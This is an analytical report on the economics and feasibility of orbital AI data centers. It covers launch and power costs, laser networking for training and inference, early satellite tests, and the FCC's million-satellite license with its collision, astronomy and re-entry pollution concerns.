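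Some AI companies may end up paying 25 cents, though that sounds very high for an industrial customer. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) modeled off-grid sites across the United States. In west Texas, solar panels and batteries that cover 99% of the hours in a year deliver power at 27 cents. The price is 21 cents at a dry site in Colorado and 61 cents at a foggy one in northern California. The worst five-day spell of cloud drives the cost because it determines how many panels and batteries a site needs, and satellites are never under cloud.

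So at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, power in orbit would cost about as much as off-grid solar power in west Texas and clearly more than grid power. Power from large gas plants also costs much less than 25 cents, when a company can get the turbines. Orbit therefore has its best chance of competing on cost when a buyer can get neither a grid connection nor gas.

### What a year's head start is worth

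Such a buyer may not care much about a 20% premium. Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power for a* (2026) reports that getting power can take five to fifteen years in the most congested places. A cheaper option that arrives in 2031 may therefore be worse than an expensive one that arrives in 2029.

Newkirk and colleagues estimate the cost of the delay by assuming that a company could rent out one of Nvidia's older H100 processors for $2.40 an hour. A site with 100,000 of them, which needs about 131 megawatts, would then earn $2.1 billion a year, or about $16,000 per kilowatt. A company that already has the chips would lose all of that revenue for each year of delay, while one that has yet to buy them would lose only the profit. Subtracting Epoch's yearly cost of $8,500 per kilowatt leaves a profit of about $7,500, but this estimate is rough because Epoch modeled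 newer chips.

Other sources put very different values on a year's delay. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, a policy report, estimates that it costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or $5,000 per kilowatt. SpaceX claims that new capacity on land pays for itself in less than a year. At van Berkel's building costs, that would make a year worth at least $35,000 per kilowatt.

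| Basis | What one year is worth, per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment, loss over the site's life | Over $5,000 |
| Rental income less Epoch's yearly cost | About $7,500 |
| Rental income, chips already bought | About $16,000 |
| SpaceX's claim about payback | $35,000 or more |

Turyshev's premium of 19 to 29% comes to about $8,000 to $12,000 per kilowatt over five years. On the rental figure, a company with idle chips would recover that if orbit got them running six to nine months sooner. On Carnegie's figure, it would need about two years. An earlier start can therefore justify a premium of this size, but it can't easily justify today's launch prices. Launching AI1 on a Falcon 9 would cost $47,000 to $60,000 per kilowatt, and even a company with idle chips would have to get them running three or four years sooner to recover that.

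The gain has to be measured against the fastest alternative on land, however, and the grid is rarely the fastest. These are the waiting times that Newkirk and colleagues use, applied to a company that starts in December 2026:

| Source of power | Wait | Computing starts |
|---|---|---|
| Off-grid solar panels and batteries | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Gas turbines on site | 3 to 4 years | December 2029 to December 2030 |
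| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years | Mid-2029 to December 2031 |

Musk's latest date for computing in orbit at "massive scale" is 2029. Off-grid solar would be ready sooner even if SpaceX kept to its schedule. SpaceX's own sites in Memphis opened in months, so building on the ground can take less than two years. When Newkirk and colleagues count the value of lost computing, off-grid solar becomes the cheapest option in 85% of American locations, even though its power is expensive. If gas plants take only three years, the share is still about 55%. Speed is a good argument, but for the next few years it favors off-grid solar with batteries over satellites.

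That could change once SpaceX has a production line. A satellite already in stock might be running weeks after a customer orders it. But if orbit were that attractive, customers would soon fill every Starship and have to wait for launches as they now wait for turbines. SpaceX could also raise its prices until it captured most of the benefit of speed.

Orbit is therefore unlikely to be the cheapest place for AI computing by early 2029. That would require routine reuse of Starship, satellites near 10 kg/kW and very few early failures, all within little more than two years. A premium of 10 to 30% over computing on the ground is much more plausible in the early 2030s, and companies with chips but no power to run them would pay it.

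## Which AI work could run in orbit

A company with idle chips might pay extra for computing in orbit, but only if satellites can do the work it needs. Most AI work is either training, which builds a model on many linked chips, or inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Inference suits satellites much better because one satellite can answer a request by itself, while the chips in a large training run have to exchange enormous amounts of data.

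### How much data the chips exchange

When a company trains a very large model, each rack or small group of racks usually holds a full copy of it. Each copy gets a share of every batch of text, and the racks calculate how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should change to fit that share. The racks must average these proposed changes, called gradients, before the next step so that the copies stay identical. This averaging is called all-reduce. In van Berkel's model of a trillion-parameter training run, 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes in total, cross the middle of the network at every step.

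Communication slows training even on land. Van Berkel cites work by the Belgian research institute IMEC in which communication took 20 to 50% of the time needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, depending on the chip generation.

Inference needs only the model, the request and the conversation so far, and one rack can hold all of them. The Nvidia computer planned for AI1 has about 20 terabytes of fast memory, and a trillion-parameter model takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter. According to van Berkel, inference is limited by the speed of the chips' memory, not by the network. A rack in orbit should therefore produce an answer about as fast as the same rack on the ground. Requests from different users are also independent, so a thousand satellites can serve a thousand times as many people as one can, without exchanging data.

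### 8,000 racks against 8,000 satellites

Van Berkel compares a one-gigawatt data center of 8,000 racks with 8,000 satellites of about 100 kilowatts each, and treats a rack and a satellite as equally powerful computers. On land, layers of switches give each rack a short path to every other, but in orbit each satellite has laser links to a few neighbors, so data for a distant satellite has to pass through many others.

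The paper describes two possible layouts. One is a flat grid of 89 by 90 satellites with four links each, and the other is a cube with 20 satellites along each edge and six links each. In both, extra links join the opposite edges.

Van Berkel judges the networks by their bisection bandwidth, which is the amount of data that can pass between two halves of the network each second. It is a good measure for all-reduce because the gradients from each half have to reach the other. The satellites have lasers like Starlink's, which carry 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) a second.

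| | Racks on land | Flat grid of satellites | Cube of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of each link | 100 GB/s | 12.5 GB/s | 12.5 GB/s |
| Bisection bandwidth | 28,800 TB/s | 2.25 TB/s | 10 TB/s |
| Delay across the network | 4 microseconds | 1,800 microseconds | 600 microseconds |

The cube's figure of 10 terabytes a second follows from its 800 links across a cut through the middle. Of these, 400 connect neighbors and 400 join opposite faces, and each carries 12.5 gigabytes a second.

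Training needs far more. At the usual efficiency of about 50%, the 8,000 racks perform 2 × 10²¹ useful operations a second, and in van Berkel's model they perform 500,000 operations for each byte that crosses the middle of the network:

2 × 10²¹ ÷ 500,000 = 4 × 10¹⁵ bytes a second, or 4,000 TB/s

The network on land has seven times that capacity. The cube has one four-hundredth of the land network's capacity, so a training run that takes three months on land would take about a century in the cube. Van Berkel concludes that training the largest models competitively in orbit within two to three years is "not credible" and that even ten years looks optimistic.

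Lasers a hundred times faster, at 10 terabits a second, would give the cube about 1,000 TB/s. The three-month run would then take a year. Larger satellites wouldn't help by themselves. If each satellite had eight times as much computing, the cube would shrink to 10 satellites along each edge, and only a quarter as many links would cross the middle. The gradients would stay the same size. Van Berkel also suggests adding satellites that act only as switches, to imitate the network on land, but this would require thousands of precisely steered beams.

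Much of the gap comes from one assumption. The number of operations per byte depends on how much text the racks process between one all-reduce and the next:

Operations per byte = (6 ÷ 12) × tokens in each batch

The 6 is the number of operations for each parameter and token, and the 12 is the number of bytes per parameter. Van Berkel assumes batches of a million tokens. At that size, 8,000 racks would finish a step in three milliseconds, with only 125 tokens for each rack, and it is hard to see why anyone would use so many racks that way. Meta used batches of up to 16 million tokens for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Larger batches reduce the traffic in proportion:

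| Tokens in each batch | Traffic needed | Cube, Starlink-class lasers | Cube, lasers 100 times faster | Flat grid, lasers 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4,000 TB/s | 1/400 of full speed | 1/4 | 1/18 |
| 16 million | 250 TB/s | 1/25 of full speed | Full speed | 9/10 |

These speeds are somewhat higher than satellites would achieve, because the common all-reduce methods for such grids send data across the middle more than once. Batch size is also limited, since beyond some point the extra text stops improving the model. Even so, the table suggests that a gigawatt of satellites can't train one large model at a sensible speed with today's lasers on either assumption, but probably could with lasers a hundred times faster.

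### Google's 81 satellites

Google's engineers also think each link between satellites needs to carry about 10 terabits a second, and they propose to achieve this by flying the satellites very close together. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the power that reaches the receiver falls with the square of the distance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a receiver 5,000 kilometers away gets at most 1.6 microwatts. The fast equipment used in data centers needs about 240 microwatts to carry 24 channels of 400 gigabits each. Satellites a few hundred meters apart would receive more power than they need, and each could fit several separate beams into one small telescope.

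The paper describes 81 satellites flying in a flat formation with a one-kilometer radius, at an altitude of about 650 kilometers. The gap between neighbors varies from roughly 100 to 200 meters. The satellites follow slightly different orbits that all take the same time, so the formation changes shape twice per orbit and then recovers with very little propellant. The Earth's bulge at the equator would slowly distort the formation, but the engineers found that a small change to the formation's proportions would keep this drift below 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer from the center.

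So far this formation exists only in calculations. In a bench test over a short distance, the team sent 800 gigabits a second each way, about a twelfth of the rate it needs. Google plans to launch two satellites in 2027 to test laser links in orbit, according to Stanciuc's *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (2026).

Van Berkel's own method implies that, if the lasers worked, a formation of this size could train a trillion-parameter model at close to normal efficiency. Nine rows of nine satellites, with links between opposite edges, would have a bisection bandwidth of about 22 TB/s. At the same computing power per satellite, they would need 40 TB/s with batches of a million tokens, or 20 TB/s with two million.

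Eighty-one satellites of 100 kilowatts each would provide only about 8 megawatts. Van Berkel estimates that the largest training runs use tens of megawatts, and that this power grows 2.2-fold each year. A formation of 8,000 satellites with the same spacing would have a radius of about 10 kilometers, because the number of satellites that fit grows with the square of the radius. The cube would be even harder to fly, and its satellites could block one another's sunlight.

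### Training that synchronizes rarely

Averaging less often also reduces the traffic. Training can keep all-reduce and use it hundreds of times less often, so Van Berkel seems too pessimistic in seeing no obvious alternative to it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo, in 2023. Several groups of chips each train their own copy of the model for about 500 steps before combining the results. In tests with eight groups, the final model was as good as one trained by combining results after every step, although the groups communicated 500 times less. The models tested had at most 400 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

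Later projects have trained larger models. In January 2025, a Google DeepMind team described Streaming DiLoCo, which sends one part of the model at a time while training continues. In tests on models with up to 4 billion parameters, it reduced the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100. In March 2026, the Covenant-72B project used a related method to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using groups of chips connected only by the internet. Starlink's lasers are much faster than most internet connections, so a few dozen AI1 satellites could probably train a similar model. Training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 250 times as much computation as Covenant-72B, and nobody has shown that infrequent synchronization works as well at that scale.

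Dividing van Berkel's 4,000 TB/s by 500 gives 8 TB/s, which even the cube with Starlink-class lasers could carry, but this calculation treats each of the 8,000 satellites as a separate group. Returns diminished beyond eight groups in the original DiLoCo tests, and thousands of copies that each trained alone for 500 steps would probably combine badly. A more plausible design has a few large groups, with fast lasers inside each group and slower links between them. Eight of Google's formations would provide about 65 megawatts. DiLoCo makes these formations more useful, but the design still needs them and their lasers, which Google has not yet flown.

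Some training could run on a single satellite. At the speed van Berkel assumes for a rack, one satellite could repeat GPT-3's full training in about two weeks, and adapting an existing model to a special task takes much less work. Training on one satellite avoids the traffic between satellites that van Berkel objects to. If the operator loads the data in advance, the satellite also exchanges little data with the ground, a condition Turyshev sets for any computing that satellites do for users on Earth.

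Reinforcement learning is another partial exception. In it, a model attempts problems, software scores the attempts, and engineers use the scores to update the model. Producing the attempts is inference, and it takes much of the computing. Satellites could produce the attempts while a data center on land updated the model. In 2025 the startup Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model in a similar way, with contributors' computers around the world generating the attempts. The satellites would need each new version of the model, but sending a terabyte over one Starlink-class laser takes only 80 seconds.

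The silent errors that radiation causes are a further reason to start with inference.

### Data links to the ground

Every request from a user on Earth has to travel up to a satellite and every answer has to come back. Turyshev measures this burden as communication intensity:

Γ = bits sent between space and ground ÷ joules of energy used by the chips

The most data a satellite can handle per joule of computing is its average data rate to the ground divided by the power of its chips. An AI1 satellite with 120 kilowatts of computing and one laser of 100 gigabits a second could handle about 830,000 bits per joule if it had the link to itself all the time. But Turyshev notes that average rates fall well below peak rates because ground stations are often out of view, clouds block lasers, satellites have to take turns at gateways and relays, and beams lose power when the pointing is slightly off.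 If AI1 averaged a tenth of its peak rate, its limit would be 83,000 bits per joule.

The table applies this test to four kinds of request. The sizes and energies are round numbers for illustration, although 1,000 joules for a text answer is close to the figure Google published in 2025 for a typical request to its Gemini chatbot.

| Request | Data up and down | Energy | Bits per joule | Traffic if a 120 kW satellite did nothing else |
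|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question in text | 10 kilobytes | 1,000 J | 80 | 10 megabits/s |
| Generate a short video | 10 megabytes | 2,000,000 J | 40 | 5 megabits/s |
| Search an hour of uploaded video | 2 gigabytes | 200,000 J | 80,000 | 10 gigabits/s |
| Label a photo with a small model | 5 megabytes | 10 J | 4,000,000 | 480 gigabits/s |

Answering questions in text is well suited to orbit because it needs little bandwidth. A satellite answering about a hundred questions a second would need no more than a slow home internet connection provides. A gigawatt of such satellites would exchange about 80 gigabits a second with the ground. In 2023, NASA's TBIRD mission sent 200 gigabits a second to the ground from one small satellite, the record that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite, though only during short passes. Generating video is even better suited to orbit, because the chips do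 so much work for each byte they send. The least suitable jobs are those in which people upload a lot of data for a little calculation, such as sorting photo libraries, and there is no reason to send those to space.

Delay is a smaller problem for most requests. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit passes over places where it is roughly sunrise or sunset, so a user near the equator at midday may be about 10,000 kilometers from the nearest one. Light takes 67 milliseconds to make the round trip, and relays would add more. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice. An AI agent that contacted servers on Earth 200 times during an hour of programming would lose about 20 seconds if each contact took an extra 100 milliseconds. The delay matters more in spoken conversation, and much more for controlling machines.

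An agent that constantly reads from a company's database could still exceed the data limit. The company could copy the database to the satellite, but it might have legal reasons not to, and it would have to keep the copy up to date. Orbit is therefore better suited to public chatbots, programming agents that work with modest amounts of code, and processing large batches of documents that operators can upload once.

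### What has run in orbit so far

Starcloud, an American startup backed by Nvidia, launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 graphics processor in November 2025. In December it used the satellite to run Gemma, Google's family of small open models, and to train nanoGPT, a teaching program that fits easily on one chip. 凤凰网 describes this as the first training of a large model in space, but nanoGPT is small. On the ground, its standard exercise with Shakespeare's works takes about three minutes on Nvidia's older A100.

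An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 120-kilowatt rack planned for AI1 would draw about 170 times as much. Starcloud's first satellite showed that a data center processor can survive launch and do useful calculations in orbit. It carried only one processor, so it couldn't test the network between processors that makes training hard. In May 2026 Starcloud ordered Starlink lasers for its next 25 satellites, which should provide more evidence about links than the first satellite did.

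Google launched its own test satellite on October 1, 2026. Beals (2026) writes in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* that Google built it with the satellite company Planet and launched it on a shared SpaceX flight. The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator, Ruwitch and Brumfiel (2026) report in *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*. It carries four of Google's TPU chips and generates up to one kilowatt. Stanciuc reports that this is enough power to run only one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes.

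After about three weeks of checks, Google's team asked its prototype satellite for a haiku about being in space. The satellite wrote it using Gemma 4 and returned it while passing over Svalbard, Norway. The team then asked for limericks and for reports on the satellite's own systems. *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) calls the haiku the first AI response from a "data center class TPU in orbit". That claim is specific to TPUs, as Starcloud had run a Gemma model in orbit on a different kind of chip ten months earlier.

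One kilowatt for 20 minutes is a third of a kilowatt-hour, which a 120-kilowatt rack uses in ten seconds. AI1 is supposed to run such a rack almost without interruption for years. Running time matters as much as power, because a satellite that computes only in short runs can charge a battery and radiate leftover heat between them. Google's next tests will cover heat and radiation.

Smaller computers are already useful on satellites that collect their own data. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the satellite operator Loft Orbital ran a model that interprets both images and text, which Loft Orbital's *NASA Puts Google’s Gemma Large Language Model in Orbit* (2026) describes as the first reported in orbit. The company Satlyt is shrinking models for tasks such as diagnosing faults on board. It tests them on Nvidia's Jetson Nano, which draws about ten watts, and has prepared software for up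 to 50 spacecraft this year, according to Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma*. This demand is real, but a hundred million such computers would together use only about a gigawatt.

### What could move, and what "only" would then mean

If SpaceX can launch enough working satellites, text chat, programming agents, video generation and the inference part of reinforcement learning could all move to orbit. So could training jobs that fit on one satellite. Together these probably make up more than half of AI computing, and they are growing fast. Training the largest models will almost certainly still happen on land in 2029, because doing it in orbit would require either satellites flying in close formation, linked by lasers that Google has tested only on a bench, or a version of DiLoCo that works at a far larger scale.

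Even if every rocket flew on time, AI companies would still need new capacity on land, or a way to free some of the capacity they have, to train larger models. Training larger models is one of the ways they scale, so Musk's forecast that orbit will be the "only way to scale AI" by 2029 would be wrong if taken literally.

They could free a good deal of it. Suppose that land had 100 gigawatts of AI computing, divided equally between training and inference, and could add no more. If companies moved all their inference to orbit, they could use the other 50 gigawatts for training. Van Berkel cites a forecast in which training capacity grows by 22% a year, and at that rate training would take about three and a half years to fill the space. During those years, AI as a whole could grow only by adding satellites, even though all the large training runs stayed on the ground. (Scattered inference sites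 would be awkward for one very large run, unless DiLoCo or something like it could link them.)

This most favorable reading of Musk's "only" could hold even though satellites can't train large models, but launching enough satellites would be difficult. Orbit would have to take over 50 gigawatts in three and a half years, or about 14 gigawatts a year, and also absorb all the growth in inference. Even 300 Starship flights in 2029 would probably add no more than about 1.5 gigawatts.

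Musk expects all AI computing to move to space eventually, which would have to include training the largest models. Google's two satellites in 2027 will be the first real test of whether the necessary laser links work in orbit, but with only one link between them, they can't show whether thousands of links will work together.

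## Limits on satellite numbers: permits, collisions, the night sky and the atmosphere

SpaceX already has the main permit it needs for its satellites. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites that use radio, approved the company's plan for up to a million of them. This supports Musk's argument about permits, because nobody could get one agency to approve that much computing on land within ten months. But satellites can collide, spoil telescope images and leave metal in the atmosphere when they burn up. With enough satellites, these effects would limit growth in orbit even if permits were easy to get.

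### One license for a million satellites

SpaceX applied to the FCC for permission to operate orbital data centers on January 30, citing "the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI", as Fortune (2026) reported. It wanted to fly the satellites at altitudes of roughly 500 to 2,000 kilometers (310 to 1,240 miles), according to Catenaa's *FCC Reviews SpaceX Orbital AI Plan* (2026). The FCC accepted the application for filing five days later and gave objectors until March 6 to respond, according to its notice, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

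The FCC took much longer over Starlink. In 2020, SpaceX asked to launch nearly 30,000 second-generation Starlink satellites. The agency allowed 7,500 in 2022 and another 7,500 this January. SatNews (2026) reports that the FCC put off a decision on the other 14,988, planned for orbits above 600 kilometers.

The new license has the same dividing line. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that the license covers six altitude bands, and that SpaceX can use the two below 600 kilometers now. The other four start at 686 kilometers or higher, and SpaceX must file a final plan for avoiding debris before launching anything there. The highest approved altitude is 1,002 kilometers, about half of what SpaceX requested, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026).

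To keep the license, SpaceX must have one satellite working in its assigned orbit by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the rest by 2040. These are the FCC's deadlines, so they don't indicate what SpaceX could do by 2029.

The deadlines follow the same pattern as those of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that registers satellite frequencies so that operators in different countries don't interfere with each other. An operator files through its own government and often has to coordinate with companies that filed earlier. It has seven years to bring a first satellite into use. After those seven years, it has two years to reach 10% of its planned fleet, five to reach 50% and seven to reach 100%. If the operator falls behind, the ITU reduces the number of satellites it can register.

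The ITU's rules keep companies from reserving frequencies for fleets they never build, but the rules don't cap the number of satellites. They matter less for AI satellites than for most others, because lasers will carry the main traffic and the ITU doesn't regulate lasers. SpaceX needs radio mainly as a backup, to track and command satellites whose lasers have failed.

SpaceX's rivals have applied for far fewer satellites than its million. Blue Origin has applied for 51,600 and Starcloud for up to 88,000, according to Marcy (2026), in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*. If each of Blue Origin's satellites matched the upgraded AI1, they would provide about 9 gigawatts of computing, compared with 175 for SpaceX's. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that SpaceX's application is the only one of its kind the FCC has approved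 so far.

### Objections the FCC set aside

The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, asked the FCC for a "robust technical review" covering pollution from launches and re-entries as well as radio interference. The American Astronomical Society (AAS) objected to the effect on telescopes. According to Smith, the FCC ruled that effects on the environment and on astronomy are outside its jurisdiction. After the decision, the AAS said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and pointed out that no other licensing agency can consider astronomy either.

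Some objectors questioned whether the FCC could lawfully skip an environmental review. In *Comment*, Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear (2026) addressed whether the decision falls under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of major decisions. Bear is a former top lawyer at the White House office that oversees the law. Environmental groups complained about the missing review again after the approval (Common Dreams, *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval*, 2026).

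A lawsuit over the missing review is possible, but it would probably not stop the satellites. In July 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's 2022 license for 7,500 Starlink satellites against a very similar challenge from the International Dark-Sky Association. Judges might examine a license for a million satellites more closely, but SpaceX could normally keep launching while they decided.

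### Traffic in a dawn-dusk orbit

Ground radars track objects larger than about 10 centimeters, and computers predict which will pass close to each other. When the chance of a collision is too high, one satellite fires its thrusters briefly, usually hours ahead, to shift its path slightly. Starlink satellites do this automatically. In mid-2025, SpaceX told the FCC that its Starlink satellites had made about 144,000 such maneuvers in six months. It had roughly 7,000 satellites then, so each one maneuvered at an average rate of about 40 times a year.

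At that rate, a million satellites would make 40 million maneuvers a year, or more than one every second. The real figure could be quite different because it depends on how orderly the traffic is.

Satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit can be arranged in orderly rings. At an altitude of 600 kilometers, a ring is about 43,800 kilometers around and has room for roughly 4,400 satellites spaced 10 kilometers apart. A million satellites would need about 230 rings at slightly different heights. Satellites in the same ring move in the same direction at nearly the same speed, so neighbors drift toward each other slowly, leaving plenty of time to avoid a collision.

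Crossing traffic is much more dangerous. Smith notes that operators can fly this orbit in either of two opposite directions, "dawn-dusk" or "dusk-dawn". If two operators chose the same height but opposite directions, their satellites would meet above the equator at a relative speed of about 15 kilometers a second. The FCC could prevent this among American companies, but it has no authority over Chinese ones, and no international body assigns lanes in low orbit.

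Other satellites already use the region. Boucher (2026), in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*, found that the first AI satellites would fly just below Canadian ones. AI satellites that SpaceX later sends to the higher bands would have to pass through the Canadian satellites' altitude on the way up, and again on the way down at the end of their lives.

Satellites can't dodge debris that nobody can track. Marcy cites European Space Agency data showing more than a million fragments between 1 and 10 centimeters across. A one-kilogram fragment that hits at 10 kilometers a second delivers about 50 million joules, roughly the energy of 12 kilograms of TNT. A collision between two satellites can create thousands of new fragments, which can hit other satellites in a chain reaction known as the Kessler syndrome.

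How long debris stays in orbit depends largely on its altitude. Below 600 kilometers, drag from the thin air usually brings a dead satellite down within a few years, but at 1,000 kilometers a satellite can stay up for decades or longer. SpaceX has lowered 4,400 Starlink satellites from about 550 kilometers to about 480 (341 to 298 miles) to reduce the risk of collisions, according to Dataconomy (2026). This move supports the FCC's caution about the higher bands.

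Marcy gives no probability of a collision for a fleet of a million satellites. Their reliability would matter most. Turyshev's target for complete losses is 1 to 3% a year, or 10,000 to 30,000 satellites in a fleet that size. If only a tenth of those could no longer steer, SpaceX would leave 1,000 to 3,000 uncontrolled satellites in orbit every year. That might be tolerable at 550 kilometers, but at 1,000 kilometers they would accumulate.

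### How bright the satellites would be

The most alarming figures about the night sky are for satellites far larger than SpaceX's. Marcy considers solar arrays 4 kilometers square, each producing 5 gigawatts. From the ground, such an array would look almost as wide as the Moon and shine at magnitude −5 to −7, which at its brightest is several times brighter than Venus. (Brighter objects have lower magnitudes, and a difference of five means a factor of 100. The faintest stars visible without a telescope are at about magnitude 6.) Dozens of these arrays would form a chain from north to south, visible for about 90 minutes after sunset and again before sunrise.

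AI1 is about 70 meters across, so from 600 kilometers away it would look like a point of light. Marcy's method still gives a useful estimate because it assumes that brightness grows with the area of the solar panels. A Starlink with 105 square meters of panels shines at magnitude 6 to 7.5. With 600 square meters, AI1 would be nearly two magnitudes brighter, at about 4 to 5.5, which is as bright as a faint star.

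But satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit pass overhead around sunset, when the sky is too bright for faint stars to be visible. An hour later, from near the equator, those at 600 kilometers would be less than 12 degrees above the western horizon. They would be about three times as far away and more than two magnitudes fainter than when overhead, so most would be invisible without binoculars. Satellites in the higher bands would stay above the horizon longer, which is one of the AAS's objections, and people at high latitudes could see some of them all night in summer.

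An expert told CBS News in December that data centers in space "would be visible from everybody's backyard" (*Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?*). That is probably too strong for AI1 if SpaceX dims it as well as it dims Starlink. The expert could be right if the dimming works less well on such a large satellite, or if its flat surfaces often reflect flashes of sunlight.

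The satellites would be a much bigger problem for telescopes. An hour after sunset, about a tenth of a ring at 600 kilometers is above the horizon, so roughly 100,000 satellites out of a million would be. They would all be crowded low in the western sky, where astronomers search at dusk for asteroids approaching from the Sun's direction.

The satellites would also glow in the infrared, because each must shed more than 100 kilowatts of heat. Van Berkel says this would be a major problem for infrared astronomy. He adds that Starlink satellites accidentally leak radio noise. LOFAR, a European radio telescope, detected three of them between 115 and 175 megahertz within 30 seconds.

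In its March reply to objectors, SpaceX (2026) said it had begun working with NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory to predict where its lasers would point and keep them away from telescopes. It also promised to continue working with radio astronomers and said it would make only limited use of radio. These are sensible responses to concerns about lasers and radio. Telescopes can also use forecasts of satellite positions to avoid a few thousand satellites, but the forecasts are of little use when there are satellites in every part of the twilight sky near the horizon.

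### What burns up after five years

SpaceX's satellites will probably last about five years. The FCC normally requires operators to bring satellites down within five years of the end of their mission. Most of each satellite vaporizes in the upper atmosphere on the way down, and the aluminum forms tiny particles of aluminum oxide, which can drift for years.

Van Berkel describes a US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) model in which 10,000 tons re-enter the atmosphere each year. The particles gather between 10 and 30 kilometers up, outside the tropics. They warm parts of the atmosphere far above that by up to 1.5 °C, and the changes weaken the ozone hole that forms each spring.

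Chemical reactions could counteract the weakening of the ozone hole, because aluminum oxide gives chlorine a surface on which it can become more destructive to ozone. Scientists are also unsure how large the particles are, which affects how long they stay in the atmosphere and how much heat they absorb.

If Musk launched a million tons of satellites a year, a hundred times the mass that NOAA modeled would eventually fall back into the atmosphere. The modeled warming can't simply be multiplied by a hundred, to 150 °C, because dense clouds of particles clump together and fall out faster, and AI satellites may contain proportionally less aluminum than today's. But an effect that NOAA could detect at 10,000 tons can't be assumed harmless at a million.

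SpaceX has asked for permission to send some of the higher satellites into disposal orbits or into orbit around the Sun instead of burning them up. GeekRadar reports that the FCC deferred the request. Leaving Earth orbit with electric thrusters like Starlink's would take propellant equal to about a third of the satellite's mass, and therefore about a third more rocket flights.

### Compared with data centers on land

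SpaceX called orbital data centers "the most environmentally responsible" choice, and it has a good case against gas on carbon emissions. A gigawatt of computing powered by a gas plant emits about 3.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or 17.5 million over five years. Launching a gigawatt of orbital computing would take about 200 Starship flights if the hardware weighs 20 kilograms per kilowatt, and those flights would emit roughly 0.6 million tons.

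Satellites also make no neighborhood noise, use no local water and put no exhaust into the air around Memphis. But a data center on the ground that runs on solar panels and batteries also avoids most of the carbon emissions and exhaust, without leaving metal in the upper atmosphere.

The harms from data centers on the ground and from satellites also fall on different people. Neighbors of a noisy data center can vote for a moratorium, as many did this year. A million satellites would affect people in every country, and almost none of them have a say in what the FCC decides.

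### How many satellites before these limits matter

The table shows how the effects grow with the amount of computing SpaceX adds each year. It assumes upgraded AI1 satellites that orbit at 600 kilometers, weigh 20 kilograms per kilowatt and last five years. The night-sky figures include only one year's launches.

| Added in orbit each year | Satellites launched | Above the horizon an hour after sunset | Mass burning up each year, five years later | Compared with NOAA's 10,000 tons |
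|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 GW | 8,600 | 900 | 30,000 tons | 3 times |
| 10 GW | 57,000 | 6,000 | 200,000 tons | 20 times |
| 100 GW | 571,000 | 60,000 | 2 million tons | 200 times |

At Musk's target of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the last two columns would be half as large.

SpaceX's license covers as many satellites as the company could plausibly have in orbit by 2029. Even 57,000 satellites would fill only about 13 rings at the spacing described above, so they should fit below 600 kilometers, where SpaceX already has permission to operate. A bad collision could still halt launches for months, and the new president who takes office in January 2029 may appoint regulators less friendly to SpaceX. Starship's flight rate is more likely than either of these to delay the move to space beyond Musk's date.

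The license would limit Musk's longer-term plans. If SpaceX launched 100 gigawatts of satellites a year, it would reach the limit of a million satellites in 21 months. If each satellite lasts five years, maintaining a fleet of a million would take 200,000 replacements a year. Those replacements would total only 35 gigawatts, and all of them would go to keeping the fleet at 175 gigawatts. SpaceX could build more powerful satellites or ask for a larger license, but either way the mass burning up in the atmosphere would keep growing.

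Pollution from re-entry could become a serious concern long before the license limit does, since even 1.5 gigawatts a year would exceed what NOAA modeled. Satellites launched in 2029 wouldn't burn up until about 2034, so any restrictions would probably come too late to affect Musk's date. But they would threaten the growth he expects afterward, when SpaceX would have to replace its first large fleets while launching larger ones.
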